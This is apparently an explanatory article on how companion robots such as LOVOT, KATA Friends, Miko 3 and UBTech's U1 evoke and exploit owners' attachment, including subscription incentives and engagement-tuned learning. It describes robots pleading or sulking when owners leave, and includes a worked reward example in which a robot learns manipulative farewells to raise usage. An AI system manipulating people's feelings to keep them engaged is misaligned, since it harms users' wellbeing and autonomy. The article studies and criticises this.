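# Emotional manipulation by companion robots: how it works and what it does to owners

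## What is a companion robot, and who gains when its owner grows attached?

A companion robot is a physical robot that people buy, or receive from a hospital or care home, mainly for company, affection or emotional support. Many look like small animals and a few look like people. They move, make sounds, react to touch and increasingly talk. Sony's robot dog Aibo opened the market in 1999. According to The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026), the Japanese range now also includes Poketomo, a palm-sized talking meerkat from Sharp; Moflin, a robot pet from Casio; and Mirumi, which clips to a bag and moves its head at a sound or a touch. Here, "owner" means the person who lives with the robot and is the target of its emotional behaviour, even if someone else paid for it, such as a parent buying one for a child or a daughter buying one for a father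 who lives alone.

Researchers used to define companion robots more strictly. Baumgaertner and Weiss, in *Do Emotions Matter in the Ethics of Human-Robot Interaction?*, quote a 2005 definition by the roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues, which requires a robot companion to be useful by carrying out tasks for people and also to behave in a socially acceptable way. Many companion robots sold today, such as Mirumi, are not meant to carry out tasks.

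Unlike a household appliance, a companion robot fails at its job if nobody likes it. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) cites evidence of emotional attachment among owners of cleaning robots and among soldiers who work alongside bomb-disposal robots, but a vacuum cleaner still cleans the floor without that attachment.

Companion robots are harder to separate from clinical devices. Paro, a robot seal, is meant to calm residents of long-term care homes, and the Joy for All cat, which appears in The MIT Press Reader's *I Bought a Robot Cat for My Rabbit*, is meant to calm people with dementia. Staff or relatives usually choose these robots for a therapeutic purpose and can judge them by it. But the same hardware can serve both markets. Casio sells Moflin to the public and since February 2026 has also supplied it to a Tokyo hospital, where it keeps young patients company.

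A companion chatbot offers conversation but has no body, so it cannot follow its user down the hallway or sit on a lap. When a robot runs on the same language software as a chatbot, we can learn something from chatbot research about how the robot talks, but little about the effects of its touch or movement.

### Three products

The smart-home company SwitchBot sells a $699 robot called KATA Friends. It is plump and bear-like, with wheels, screens for eyes and a camera for a nose. SwitchBot advertises that it rushes to the door when its owner comes home and stays close when the owner feels down, and promises that "Even offline, the love never stops." Davis (2026) lived with one for two weeks for Gizmodo's *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*. It cooed when someone rubbed particular spots, and after a few days it would chirp and sprint towards Davis or his daughter when it saw them after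 time apart. Each morning its app showed a diary entry written as if by the robot. One entry compared the previous day's pats to "a quiet hug".

The U1, a life-sized humanoid with silicone skin, is at the other end of the market. The Chinese company UBTech launched it on June 30, 2026. Prices range from 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) to 990,000 yuan, according to *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026). Launch staff told Chang that the robot can hold a conversation and maintain eye contact, and that only adults may buy it. UBTech presents it as a device for daily companionship and emotional support, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026), which covers the launch, includes a stronger promise, that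 the robot "will love you unconditionally".

The tabletop humanoids made by Realbotix, a Las Vegas company, fall between the two. MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026) describes four models (Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar), which Realbotix offers as a remedy for loneliness. Buyers pay for the robot and then subscribe to interact with it. The first units ship in 2027.

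### Why people bond with machines, and why the bond runs one way

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Prescott and Robillard explain it with a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person can view a robot as a physical object (it will fall if it tips too far), as a designed object (an engineer gave it that smile), or as an agent with goals (it is listening because it wants to help). Small cues can move people from one view to another. In one experiment that Prescott and Robillard describe, children were more likely to rate an expressive robot called Zeno as "like a machine" when they saw the operator press a button on its chest than when a remote command triggered the same behaviour.

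People are also more willing to believe that a robot has intentions than that it has experiences, so an owner can sincerely believe the robot feels nothing and still react as if it wants to be near them. The resulting attachments can be serious. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony for Aibo robot dogs awaiting dismantling, like the ones Japanese priests hold for dead pets.

An owner's attachment to a companion robot is one-sided, because the robot has no feelings in return. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz makes the best-known argument that this is dangerous in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2011). He observes that even simple robots learn a little and choose their own actions, which prompts people to treat them as agents and then to grow attached. Human attachment evolved among creatures that grow attached in return.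 Empathy and guilt normally keep people from exploiting each other's affection, but a robot has neither, so whoever controls it can take advantage of the owner's trust. Scheutz gives the example of a hacker who takes over a personal robot and has it talk its owner into buying things.

One reply is that one-sided relationships are common and often harmless. Prescott and Robillard point out that admiration for a celebrity is entirely one-way, and that people value their ties to animals and to those they care for, even without equality or shared values. Baumgaertner and Weiss go further. They imagine a nursing-home resident, Eleanor, and her carer, Janice, and argue that what matters to Eleanor is how Janice behaves. Good handling can make up for a lack of kind feelings, but not the other way round. On their view, a robot that behaves well gives its owner what matters.

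This seems right about a single afternoon of care but less convincing about a relationship that lasts for years. Janice's feelings matter partly because they help to predict what she will do when nobody is checking, or when treating Eleanor badly would benefit her. Scheutz worries about exactly that situation. His proposed remedy, building robots with their own emotional processing, looks weaker than his diagnosis, since a robot with something like guilt would still run whatever update its maker sent. He has also softened his view somewhat. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, looks for ways to rethink the relationship so that owners keep the benefits of attachment with less of the risk.

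Hackers rarely break into companion robots. The company that made the robot normally controls its software, so the risk of manipulation depends a good deal on how that company earns its money.

### How makers earn money from attachment

The simplest arrangement is a single sale. The maker is paid before the owner has had time to grow attached, so it profits when buyers expect a bond, and its incentive is mostly to advertise one. UBTech's U1 comes closest to this. UBTech's chief executive, Zhou Jian, announced more than 10,000 preorders at the launch, and the total had passed 13,000 by July 9, according to eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (2026). Hardly any of those buyers can have lived with a U1 by then. Attachment that develops later helps the maker indirectly, through recommendations and sales of the next model.

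When a robot comes with a subscription, its maker earns more the longer the owner keeps paying. Suppose the robot sells at price P, its owner pays a monthly fee f, and a fraction c of owners cancel each month. The average owner then pays for 1/c months, and the maker takes in P + f/c. If monthly cancellations fall from 5% to 2.5%, the average subscription lengthens from 20 months to 40 and subscription income doubles. Attachment lowers c, because a fond owner is slow to cancel, and it probably lets the maker raise f. The maker therefore gains more from an owner's reluctance to cancel than from hours of use. If conversation runs on servers that the maker pays for, the most profitable subscriber is one who would hate to lose the robot but doesn't talk to it much.

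The robot ethicist Kate Darling uses the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, to show how a company could profit from an owner's attachment. In an extract from her 2021 book *The New Breed*, published by Literary Hub, she imagines the company telling him to buy a $20,000 upgrade or lose the assistant, and him emptying his savings to pay. Her real-world example is Sony's current Aibo, a robot dog that then cost $2,899.99. It does part of its computing on Sony's servers and came with three free years of a compulsory cloud subscription. Darling accepts that a subscription is a sensible way to cover server costs, but asks whether the later fee would be based on those costs or on what a household will pay to keep its dog "alive".

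KATA Friends has a much shorter free period. SwitchBot gives each buyer a 15-day trial, after which a robot without a paid plan enters "Sleep Mode" and daily operation and communication stop. In at least one home, that was long enough for a child to grow attached. Davis's daughter had been carrying the robot around the house, and she cried when it stopped. SwitchBot says the fee pays for conversation, long-term memory, emotional interaction and continuing improvements. That justifies charging for new features and anything that needs a server, but not withdrawing the basic behaviours, which Davis found work without an internet connection and which SwitchBot itself advertises as working offline. The robot stops at about the time an owner has begun to grow attached, though this doesn't show that SwitchBot set out to exploit grief.

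The same issue arises with children's products. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that assesses media for families, examined toys with conversational AI and concluded that the features that create emotional dependency also keep customers paying. Some of these toys are marketed as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month.

SwitchBot also sells add-ons. According to the price list in its *KATA Friends Companion Care*, owners on the basic plan pay $269.99 for a repair once the warranty has ended, $329.99 for a "health check-up" and $85.99 for grooming, which includes new fur. One of each costs $685.97, almost the price of a new robot. An attached owner has a reason to pay this rather than replace the robot, as someone who regarded it as a gadget would. SwitchBot's terms strengthen that reason, because a replacement robot does not keep the old one's memories.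 The more expensive plan includes free repairs, so SwitchBot gains from those customers' subscriptions but loses money on each breakdown.

Data is the least visible source of income and the hardest to quantify. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) describes how a robotic pet could feed a "data flywheel": it is active all day, its owner praises and corrects it without being asked, and the recordings train better behaviour, which keeps the owner involved. An attached owner supplies more of this data and so is worth more to a maker that collects it. However, the paper proposes a research programme and does not report any company's practice. Some makers forgo at least part of this value. According to Chang, the U1 stores user data on the device and does not upload it.

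### What large language models changed

Companion robots used to be poor at conversation. Prescott and Robillard wrote in 2020 that a social robot could appear to talk like an adult while understanding its situation less well than a two-year-old, and that conversation worked best in narrow settings with clear goals. They thought animal-like robots that barely speak could be a sensible solution, since people expect less of them.

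Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removed much of that limit. A robot that uses one can talk about anything its owner brings up. If the software also saves notes on past conversations and supplies them to the model later, the robot can ask how last week's job interview went. The strongest models need far more computing power than a robot can carry, so they usually run on remote servers. Realbotix's Echo robots, for instance, connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Geekweek Interia's *ChatGPT dostał ludzką twarz. Za tego robota zapłacisz 237 tys. zł*. Millions of people already use these models on their phones.

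An owner in this position has bought the robot's body but still pays for access to its character. The company can change how the companion talks, raise its price or shut it down remotely, as families with the children's robot Moxie discovered when its maker closed.

Running the model inside the robot, as both the U1 and KATA Friends do, avoids some of this. It may also make the robot a worse companion, though the evidence is thin. Of two customers who left reviews on SwitchBot's product page, one complains of having the same conversations every day with a robot that arrived with "memories" of somebody else's cats and would not forget them. The other says the robot never recognised them as the same person in 20 days. Local software also doesn't guarantee independence from the maker, since KATA Friends goes to sleep without a subscription.

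### Expressing, detecting and changing emotion

Advertisements for companion robots tend to run together three abilities that need different machinery and raise different worries.

A robot can express emotion without any information about its owner's mood. The eyes of KATA Friends, for example, glisten to signal joy and droop when the battery runs low. Such displays may still move the owner a good deal, as a sad cartoon face does.

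Detecting emotion requires sensors and a model that estimates what a person feels from their face, voice, movements or body signals. It doesn't require a response, so a robot could detect sadness accurately and do nothing about it. SwitchBot says its robot recognises emotions ranging from joy to sadness. UBTech claims that the U1 distinguishes more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know who decided what the test subjects really felt.

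A robot tuned to change its owner's emotions needs a target and a feedback loop, in which it acts, measures the owner's emotional response, compares it with the target and adjusts what it does next time. For example, it might try several approaches when its owner looks sad, record which one cheers them up, and use that one more often. A robot that rolls up to its owner whenever it detects a sad face isn't tuned in this way, because it follows a fixed rule and never checks whether the visit helped. Company staff can also adjust the robot's behavior by comparing versions of the software across thousands of homes.

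This tuning can shape an owner's feelings even if the system cannot detect emotions. A system that learns only which behaviours keep its owner interacting for longer, or which ones come before a renewed subscription, may learn to look lonely at the moments when doing so produces those results.

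## How does a robot make its owner feel something?

Designers settle much of a companion robot's emotional effect before anyone switches it on, when they choose its shape, covering, sounds and movements. Even robots that adapt to their owners mostly do so within limits that engineers set. Menik and Jayalath make this point about Sony's Aibo, the animal-like MiRo, and LOVOT, a soft, rounded home robot whose Japanese maker, GROOVE X, has been unusually open about its aims.

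### Looking cute and needing help

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz used the term "baby schema" for a set of features typical of infants: a large head with a protruding forehead, large eyes, chubby cheeks and short, thick limbs. The usual explanation for their appeal is evolutionary, since parents who warmed to these features would have looked after their children better. Puppies, teddy bears and even cars with eye-like headlights trigger the same response.

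In *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond to cute robots with positive feelings and a wish to care for them. They showed people photographs of 251 robots with human-like features. One group of 156 rated how cute the robots were and what feelings they evoked, and a separate group of 152 rated how much they would like to take care of, help or protect them. Across the robots, average cuteness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with positive feelings and 0.77 with the wish to care, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants also rated younger-looking robots as cuter.

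The 0.94 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people gave both ratings and calling a robot cute is similar to reporting delight at it. The 0.77 is better evidence because the two ratings came from different people. In Perugia and colleagues' statistical model, the feelings that the robot produced accounted for about two-thirds of the link between cuteness and the wish to care. But people were reacting to pictures, and individual raters disagreed a good deal about which robots were cute. Perugia and colleagues also describe a more realistic experiment, in which researchers filmed people handling five faceless robotic plush toys for a minute each. A childlike shape and voice led people to do more caregiving, although beyond a certain point extra realism added less.

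A robot can also appear to need its owner. Design researchers Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell studied home robots such as Jibo and Kuri. In The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming*, they argue that manufacturers deliberately made these robots weak, leaving some without limbs, some unable to speak and some unable to move. This weakness puts the owner in charge and gives them something to do. Simple hardware can have the same effect. In *Robots, Love, and Sex*, Sullins (2012) recalls the Tamagotchi, a toy whose owners spent many hours feeding and tending an artificial pet.

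GROOVE X uses neediness to sell its robot, LOVOT. SSU, the company's public relations agency, describes LOVOT in *Launch PR for “LOVOT,” a Family-Type Robot that Nurtures LOVE* (2019) as a presence that "relies on and interferes with the people it lives with". On LOVOT's website, GROOVE X promises to satisfy an "innate desire to nurture and feel needed", and offers clothes for the owner to dress the robot in.

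### Gaze, touch and memory

When a robot looks at someone, it appears to be paying attention to them in particular. Sullins describes an android called Geminoid-F that sat in a Tokyo department store window for Valentine's Day 2012. It seemed to be programmed to share glances with passers-by and then turn coyly away, which drew them in to work out what it was. *Autonomously acting robot that generates and displays an eye image* (Hayashi, 2024), a GROOVE X patent, describes a robot with a small screen in its eye socket. The robot films the user's eye, extracts features from the picture and uses them to generate its own eye image.

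Like a robot that looks at its owner, one that follows them from room to room appears to have picked that person over everything else in the house. Dogs also follow their owners, so most people already have a friendly interpretation of this behavior. But to follow its owner or return their gaze, the robot has to track where they are, usually with a camera.

A companion robot can be pleasant to touch and can also respond to touch. GROOVE X's *Autonomous behavior robot that performs welcoming behavior* (2019) specifies a rounded body made of a soft, elastic material such as polyurethane, and the finished product, LOVOT, is also warm. According to GROOVE X, touch sensors cover LOVOT, so unlike an equally soft stuffed animal, it can respond when someone strokes it.

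Robots make their attention personal by remembering their owners. Embodied built its children's robot Moxie to recognise and remember people, places and things. According to Dezeen's *Moxie is a smart robot companion that teaches children life lessons*, the company said this creates trust and empathy and encourages deeper engagement. Common Sense Media found that toys with conversational AI also remember conversations, use the child's name and personalise their replies. In its poll of parents, 56% explicitly did not want such a toy to serve as a companion.

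LOVOT makes cleverer use of memory by acting shy. *Autonomously acting robot exhibiting shyness* (Hayashi, 2021) describes a component that manages the robot's familiarity with people, and according to SSU, LOVOT is sometimes shy with strangers. If it holds back from visitors, its owner can feel flattered, as though they have earned its welcome.

### Greetings and goodbyes

*Autonomously acting robot that performs a greeting action* (Hayashi, 2021), a US patent, describes how a robot can make its owner feel missed. When a sensor in the entryway detects that someone has come home, a server notifies the robot, which drives to the door and makes a friendly gesture, such as sitting down and raising a hand. The patent's first claim requires the robot's stock of gestures to include at least one "affectionate type gesture". The stated purpose is to increase empathy toward the robot.

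GROOVE X theorizes that this works because people love or hate one another in the belief that others act from free will, and a being that seems to have free will can comfort a lonely person. The owner sees the robot come to the door but not the sensor and server that sent it there. Seeing what controls the robot can weaken the effect, as it did for the children who watched an operator press Zeno's button. A patent shows what a company has thought of and wants to protect, but it is weaker evidence of what any given LOVOT does at the door.

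Protesting when the owner leaves is the cue most likely to work against the owner, because it makes leaving feel like hurting someone. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested several AI toys for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, including Miko 3, a children's robot they describe as essentially a tablet on wheels. When a tester asked to go, Miko showed a scared expression, covered its face with its hands and rocked from side to side, then proposed another activity. Asked how it would feel if the tester left, it said it would be very sad. When a tester said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video.

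Miko did not always object when a tester wanted to leave. In some exchanges it said it would be there whenever the tester wanted to come back. Grok, a talking toy rocket from the company Curio, was also inconsistent. It cheerfully told one tester "Catch you later, space explorer," but when another tester was leaving, it expressed disappointment and suggested they do something fun together instead. Murray and colleagues did not measure whether such farewells keep people from leaving, which would take experiments to determine.

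### Is cuteness a deceptive pattern?

A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is a design that benefits a product's maker by steering users against their own interests. The term comes from websites that hide the unsubscribe button or slip extra software into an installation. Lacey and Caudwell argue that the cuteness of home robots can be a deceptive pattern too.

According to Perugia and colleagues, Lacey and Caudwell make three points about cute robots. A cute robot invites people to interact on impulse, so they may not stop to consider the terms of service. Its big eyes often conceal cameras, so a baby-like feature disguises data collection. Its apparent helplessness also makes owners feel in control of a device that may be gathering information about them. In The Conversation, Lacey and Caudwell also cite the media scholar Luke Stark's observation that the more warmly people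 feel about a device, the less they guard their privacy around it.

One could reply that a robot's cuteness, like a teddy bear's, is not deceptive because it is openly on display. A hidden unsubscribe button works only if the user fails to find it, whereas anyone buying a LOVOT can see that it is cute and probably wants it for that reason. GROOVE X, which makes LOVOT, says on its website that the robot was born "to be loved by you".

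This reply works as a defence of cuteness alone, but it doesn't address what the cuteness may distract people from. An owner can admire the robot's eyes without noticing the camera behind them. Openness doesn't guarantee protection either. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) cites research in which deceptive patterns worked even on people who knew they were being manipulated, though that research concerned online interfaces, not robots. The accusation is therefore fair when a maker pairs an appealing face with cameras or contract terms that a calmer buyer would question, but not when the maker puts those things in plain view, because the robot is then just an attractive product.

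It is unclear how often cuteness lowers people's guard around a robot. Perugia and colleagues think their results appear to support Lacey and Caudwell's concerns, but they never asked anyone to share data or accept terms. Two of the trust experiments they review found that baby-like features made robots seem more trustworthy, but another found no difference.

Cuteness also wears off. Lacey and Caudwell cite the design scholar Jonathan Chapman, who likens a cute object to a film that repeats its incredible opening line all the way through. Cuteness probably has most influence around the time of purchase, and after that the robot has to rely on its behaviour to affect its owner. In *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* (2023), Dula, Rosero and Phillips focus on behaviour rather than appearance and argue that companies could program robots to exploit the owner's one-sided bond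 with them. They worry most about children and the elderly.

### Variance and mimesis

The philosopher Sullins sorts emotional robots by how human they are meant to seem. In what he calls "variance", the robot expresses moods through its face and body but remains recognisably a machine, so its user doesn't expect it to behave like a person. In "mimesis", the designers go much further and want people to treat the robot as a fellow human, or at least to be unsure for a moment whether it is one. His examples of mimesis include the Geminoid androids and a sex robot called Roxxxy. Of the robots on sale now, LOVOT and KATA Friends clearly use variance, while the silicone-skinned U1 is an attempt at mimesis.

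Sullins urges particular caution about mimesis because engineers will be able to build a machine that imitates love long before they can build one that feels it, and people are poor at telling the difference. He cites experiments by the psychologists Gilbert and Jones in which people took "I love you" as sincere even when the speaker said it only after someone begged to hear it.

Sullins's distinction between variant and mimetic robots is useful, but it is a weaker guide to the strength of a bond than it may seem. Perugia and colleagues found no significant correlation between how human a robot looked and how cute people found it, so a designer can keep a robot obviously mechanical without making it less cute. Sullins also holds that a single robot cannot follow both strategies, a claim that was more plausible in 2012 than it is now. Miko 3 has the body of a machine but tells children it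 would be very sad if they left. A robot that uses a language model to talk can look like a machine (variant) and speak like a person (mimetic).

### From fixed cues to tuning

A fixed program could produce everything described so far. A tuned robot runs a five-step feedback loop. Suppose the owner comes home late.

1. **Sense.** Cameras, microphones and touch sensors record a slow walk, a flat voice and no pat on the head.
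2. **Infer.** Software turns these recordings into an estimate, perhaps that the owner is probably tired.
3. **Act.** The robot picks something from its repertoire, such as rolling over quietly and leaning against the owner's leg.
4. **Measure.** It records what happened next, for example that the owner picked it up and held it for nine minutes.
5. **Adjust.** It changes its estimate of how well that action works in that situation.

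The last step can be very simple arithmetic. The robot stores an expected result for each action in each situation, and after every attempt it moves that number a little towards what actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Here α is a small fraction that sets how fast the robot learns. If its estimate for leaning against a tired owner was four minutes and the result was nine, then with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.5. Most of the time the robot chooses the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another in case that one works better. Engineers call this method a contextual bandit, after the problem of a gambler who must work out which slot machine pays best.

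Robots have already adapted their feedback to individual people. Kaushik (2025), in *Personalized Context-aware Multimodal Robot Feedback*, built a robot exercise coach that estimates things like a person's performance and fatigue, then learns which style of feedback to give them and when. It is designed to improve the person's exercise performance, but the same method would work equally well for increasing their affection for the robot.

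Sullins describes Lovotics, a project led by Hooman Samani at the National University of Singapore, whose robots would infer a user's mood from the face, body language and physiology, then change their behaviour to maximise the user's affection. The first was a small furry pet that cooed and glowed in different colours. Sullins warns that it is hard to separate the project's achievements from its hype. He also suggests a more explicit method, based on a psychological test that shows people seven pictures of two circles, from fully apart to almost merged, and asks which best represents their relationship. A robot could give its owner the test, change its behaviour and repeat the test until the circles overlapped enough. This would tell the designers how loved the robot was, but would not show that the robot loved anyone. Sullins compares it to a thermostat, which keeps a house warm without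 caring about the people inside.

### How engagement becomes the reward

A learning system is built to increase a number called its reward. For a companion robot, the ideal reward might be how much better the owner's life is, but no sensor can measure that. Questionnaires are slow and owners tire of them, while measuring body and brain signals requires extra equipment. Engagement, meaning how often and how long the owner interacts with the robot, takes almost no effort to collect because the robot can log it automatically. It also looks like a reasonable substitute, since people generally spend more time with things they enjoy.

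Time spent with a robot becomes a poor measure of how much its owner enjoys it when the owner wants to stop. An owner who stays because the robot is good company and one who stays out of guilt can produce identical logs. If drooping its head at bedtime keeps the owner there four minutes longer, a robot rewarded for minutes of use will droop its head at bedtime more often, even if its engineers never intended this. They may have designed the droop to signal a low battery and the approach to the door as a greeting, and the algorithm then learned that doing both as the owner reaches for a coat makes the owner sit down again. A robot that uses a language model can say practically anything, so it could produce a pleading sentence that no employee ever wrote or read.

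Staff can produce the same result more slowly by comparing software versions. If they keep whichever farewell keeps more owners using the robot, they are selecting for clinging, even if nobody describes it that way.

This is awkward for definitions that depend on intention. Baroni and colleagues distinguish deceptive patterns, which designers create deliberately, from "anti-patterns", which are bad designs that result from ignorance or inexperience. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, apply both terms to interfaces that act socially, including phone notifications. Learned clinging fits neither description well, because nobody designed the plea itself, yet someone chose the reward that produced it, and a company that sees the result and leaves it in place does so deliberately.

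### What makers have disclosed about tuning

An outside observer could explain a robot's plea for its owner not to leave in at least three ways. A writer may have scripted it, a language model may have produced it by imitating how people talk, or a learning system may have kept it because it lengthened conversations. Murray and colleagues say it is unclear whether Miko's nursery-rhyme video was meant to draw children back in. Their evidence is clearer for Miko's "Daily Bonus", which was plainly designed to encourage daily use. It gives children gems for each day they play, which they can exchange for stickers.

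Several makers say their robots learn. Embodied advertised an engine called SocialX that learned about each child and kept adapting, along with software that read a child's emotional state from facial expressions. The company also tracked engagement. Its founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told The Robot Report that customers averaged 25 minutes a day for more than three months, according to Robots Around the House's forum post *SocialX allows Moxie’s processing to be hardware based*.

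Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ, a talking desktop robot for older adults, to be "proactive, empathetic, emotive", according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, and gave it a character meant to suit Americans aged 65 to 100. ElliQ learns from its conversations which suggestions to make. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that outsiders can't tell how this learning works, because the software is proprietary and the company updates it every three to four weeks. ElliQ still surprised or annoyed some users by starting conversations.

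GROOVE X continuously updates LOVOT's software over the internet and says this makes the robot's behaviour more lifelike. The company also counts how many owners still have an active contract about three years after purchase, and presents high retention as a sign of their bond with the robot.

These disclosures show that companies measure engagement or retention, that some of their robots adapt to individual owners, and that new behaviour can arrive at any time. None of them identifies the reward used to train the robots. It is reasonable to suspect that a robot on sale has taught itself to cling in order to raise engagement, since this could easily happen, but it has not been confirmed.

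### An invented example: three ways to say goodbye

Suppose a maker knows about this danger and tries to guard against it. Its robot can say goodbye in three ways, and the next morning the owner rates the previous evening out of 10. All the numbers are made up. A plain farewell adds no time and earns an 8. Hinting at a secret the robot might tell if the owner stayed adds 3 minutes and earns a 6. Pleading adds 5 minutes and earns a 3.

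The maker sets the reward as

reward = minutes + w × rating

where w is the number of minutes it would give up for one extra point of rating. The robot learns to use whichever farewell scores highest.

| Farewell | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0 | 4 | 8 | **16** |
| Hint of a secret | 3 | 6 | **9** | 15 |
| Pleading | **5** | **6.5** | 8 | 11 |

Pleading beats the hint when 5 + 3w is greater than 3 + 6w, which means w is below 0.67. The hint beats the plain farewell when 3 + 6w is greater than 8w, which means w is below 1.5. So the robot pleads at weights below 0.67, hints between 0.67 and 1.5, and lets the owner go only above 1.5.

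A maker that set w at 1 could truthfully say that it had included owners' wellbeing in the reward. It would also see an improvement, because the robot would stop pleading. But a weight that small only changes the robot's tactic. The robot would still manipulate owners into staying when they tried to leave, using a trick that draws fewer complaints.

A weight that looks safe may be too low if owners skip the morning question. Suppose the maker chooses w = 2, but owners answer only half the time and the software counts a missing answer as zero. On average, the ratings then count half as much as intended, so w is effectively 1 and the hint again scores higher.

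The problem gets worse when the robot has more farewells to choose from. Any farewell that adds m minutes and lowers the rating by d points will beat the plain one whenever w is less than m/d. That ratio is 5/5, or 1, for pleading and 3/2 for the hint. If a language model came up with a wistful remark that added only one minute but lowered the rating by only half a point, its ratio would be 2. It would therefore beat the plain farewell when w is between 3/2 and 2, where neither of the others does. As the maker raises w, the manipulative farewells that still beat the plain one are those that owners mind least, which are also the hardest to notice.

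## Could a robot use its owner's body or brain signals as feedback?

Engagement is a poor guide to what an owner feels. In his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*, David Levy, a British artificial-intelligence entrepreneur, imagined a robot that tries to make its owner love it and measures the feeling itself. The robot suggests a trip to the ballet, cooks the owner's favourite food or compliments a new haircut, then scans the owner's brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses a large hospital scanner to track blood flow. If the scan shows "a higher measure of love", the robot keeps the strategy. Otherwise it tries another. Caitrin Nicol quotes the passage in a 2008 review for The New Atlantis, *Till Malfunction Do Us Part*, and calls Levy's thesis "extreme (and terribly silly)".

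The proposal is an ordinary feedback loop that tries to increase the owner's love instead of minutes of use. The robot only needs a number that rises when the owner's love rises, available soon after each attempt. It doesn't have to love anyone or understand why the ballet worked.

An fMRI scanner can't provide this feedback in time. The owner would have to lie still inside a powerful magnet, in a room that a robot full of steel and motors could not safely enter. The scan would come hours after a dinner or compliment from the robot, and by then the trip to the hospital or a phone call from a sister could also have affected the owner's mood. The robot would have to work out which of these events caused the result, which engineers call the credit assignment problem.

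Levy also described a much simpler control, a "friction" setting for owners who he thought would want a partner who occasionally argues. The owner chooses the setting when ordering the robot and can change it later, so they know what has changed and why. In the scanning loop, the robot makes the changes itself, and the owner notices only that the companion seems more charming.

### Lovotics and the closeness test

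Hooman Samani's Lovotics project tried to turn the psychology of love into software. *A multidisciplinary artificial intelligence model of an affective robot* gives the project's aim as "a high level of emotional bond" between people and the robot. The robot was furry and carried cameras, microphones and touch sensors, according to Quartz's *Scientists believe they’ve nailed the combination that could help robots feel love*.

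Cheok, Karunanayaka and Zhang (2017), in *Lovotics*, describe three software modules that together produce the robot's behaviour. The "Artificial Endocrine System" simulates hormones, which Sullins lists as dopamine, serotonin, endorphin and oxytocin. The "Probabilistic Love Assembly" calculates how likely love is between the robot and a particular person. The third module moves the robot from one emotional state to another.

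The hormones in the robot's "endocrine" system are numbers inside the robot, not measurements of the owner's hormones. *Towards a formulation of love in human robot interaction* describes an early version of the robot that took in sound and touch, so it had no access to brain signals.

The Probabilistic Love Assembly is closer to what Levy had in mind. It uses five of the causes of falling in love that he listed: proximity, repeated exposure, attachment, similarity and attraction. Each has its own formula, and another formula combines them into a score for overall intimacy. But the presence of these causes doesn't show that the owner loves the robot, and the robot can produce some of them by itself. It can raise both proximity and repeated exposure by following its owner from room to room, even if the owner is sick of having it around.

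Sullins's loop relies instead on the owner's answer, and the robot keeps adjusting until its owner picks a pair of circles that are close enough together. The psychologists Aron and Aron developed this circle test for human couples. Couples' scores correlate with the feelings and behaviour typical of close relationships, and Aron and Aron argue that the scores predict well which couples will stay together. Samani's *The evaluation of affection in human-robot interaction* (2016) likewise adapts methods for evaluating love between people to evaluate people's affection for robots.

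The circles have an advantage over a brain scan because the owner understands the question and can refuse to answer it. But the score becomes less trustworthy when a robot is trying to raise it. People in a couple don't normally adjust their behaviour each week to get a better result on a questionnaire. An owner who faces the test every Sunday might choose closer circles out of politeness, because the robot droops after a low answer, or just to make the questions stop. The score would then rise without any change in the relationship, and its success in predicting the future of couples would not be evidence about the robot.

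### Robots that learn from EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. It responds within a fraction of a second and fits into a headset, so it avoids the two most obvious problems with Levy's scanner. Engineers have used it to build several parts of his loop, though mostly for robots that do practical tasks, not companion robots.

Esfahani and Sundararajan (2011), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to detect human satisfaction in human-robot interaction*, asked people to steer a robot by imagining movements while wearing a 14-sensor EEG headset. The robot did not always do what they had imagined, which affected how satisfied they were. Software picked out the EEG features that best separated different levels of satisfaction, then identified the level correctly 79.2% of the time. The plan was to feed this back to the robot "to maximize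 human satisfaction". This resembles Levy's idea, but the satisfaction came from the robot's obedience, not from fondness for it.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, put the feeling directly into the reward:

R = Rᵀ + Rᴴ

Rᵀ is the reward for completing the task, and Rᴴ is the reward that comes from the human. A commercial EEG headset supplied ready-made scores for excitement and stress, and Rᴴ rose with excitement and fell with stress.

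In the test, the robot had to build a tower from any three of six coloured blocks while a person at the same table wanted one particular block. If the robot took that block, the person's stress should rise, and the robot should learn to leave it alone. Learning everything from a live person would have taken too many attempts, so the robot first practised in simulation, where it found the quickest solution after about 800 rounds. When the human signal was then added, the robot began trying new approaches in response to stress, but Chakraborti and colleagues had not yet got its learning to settle reliably.

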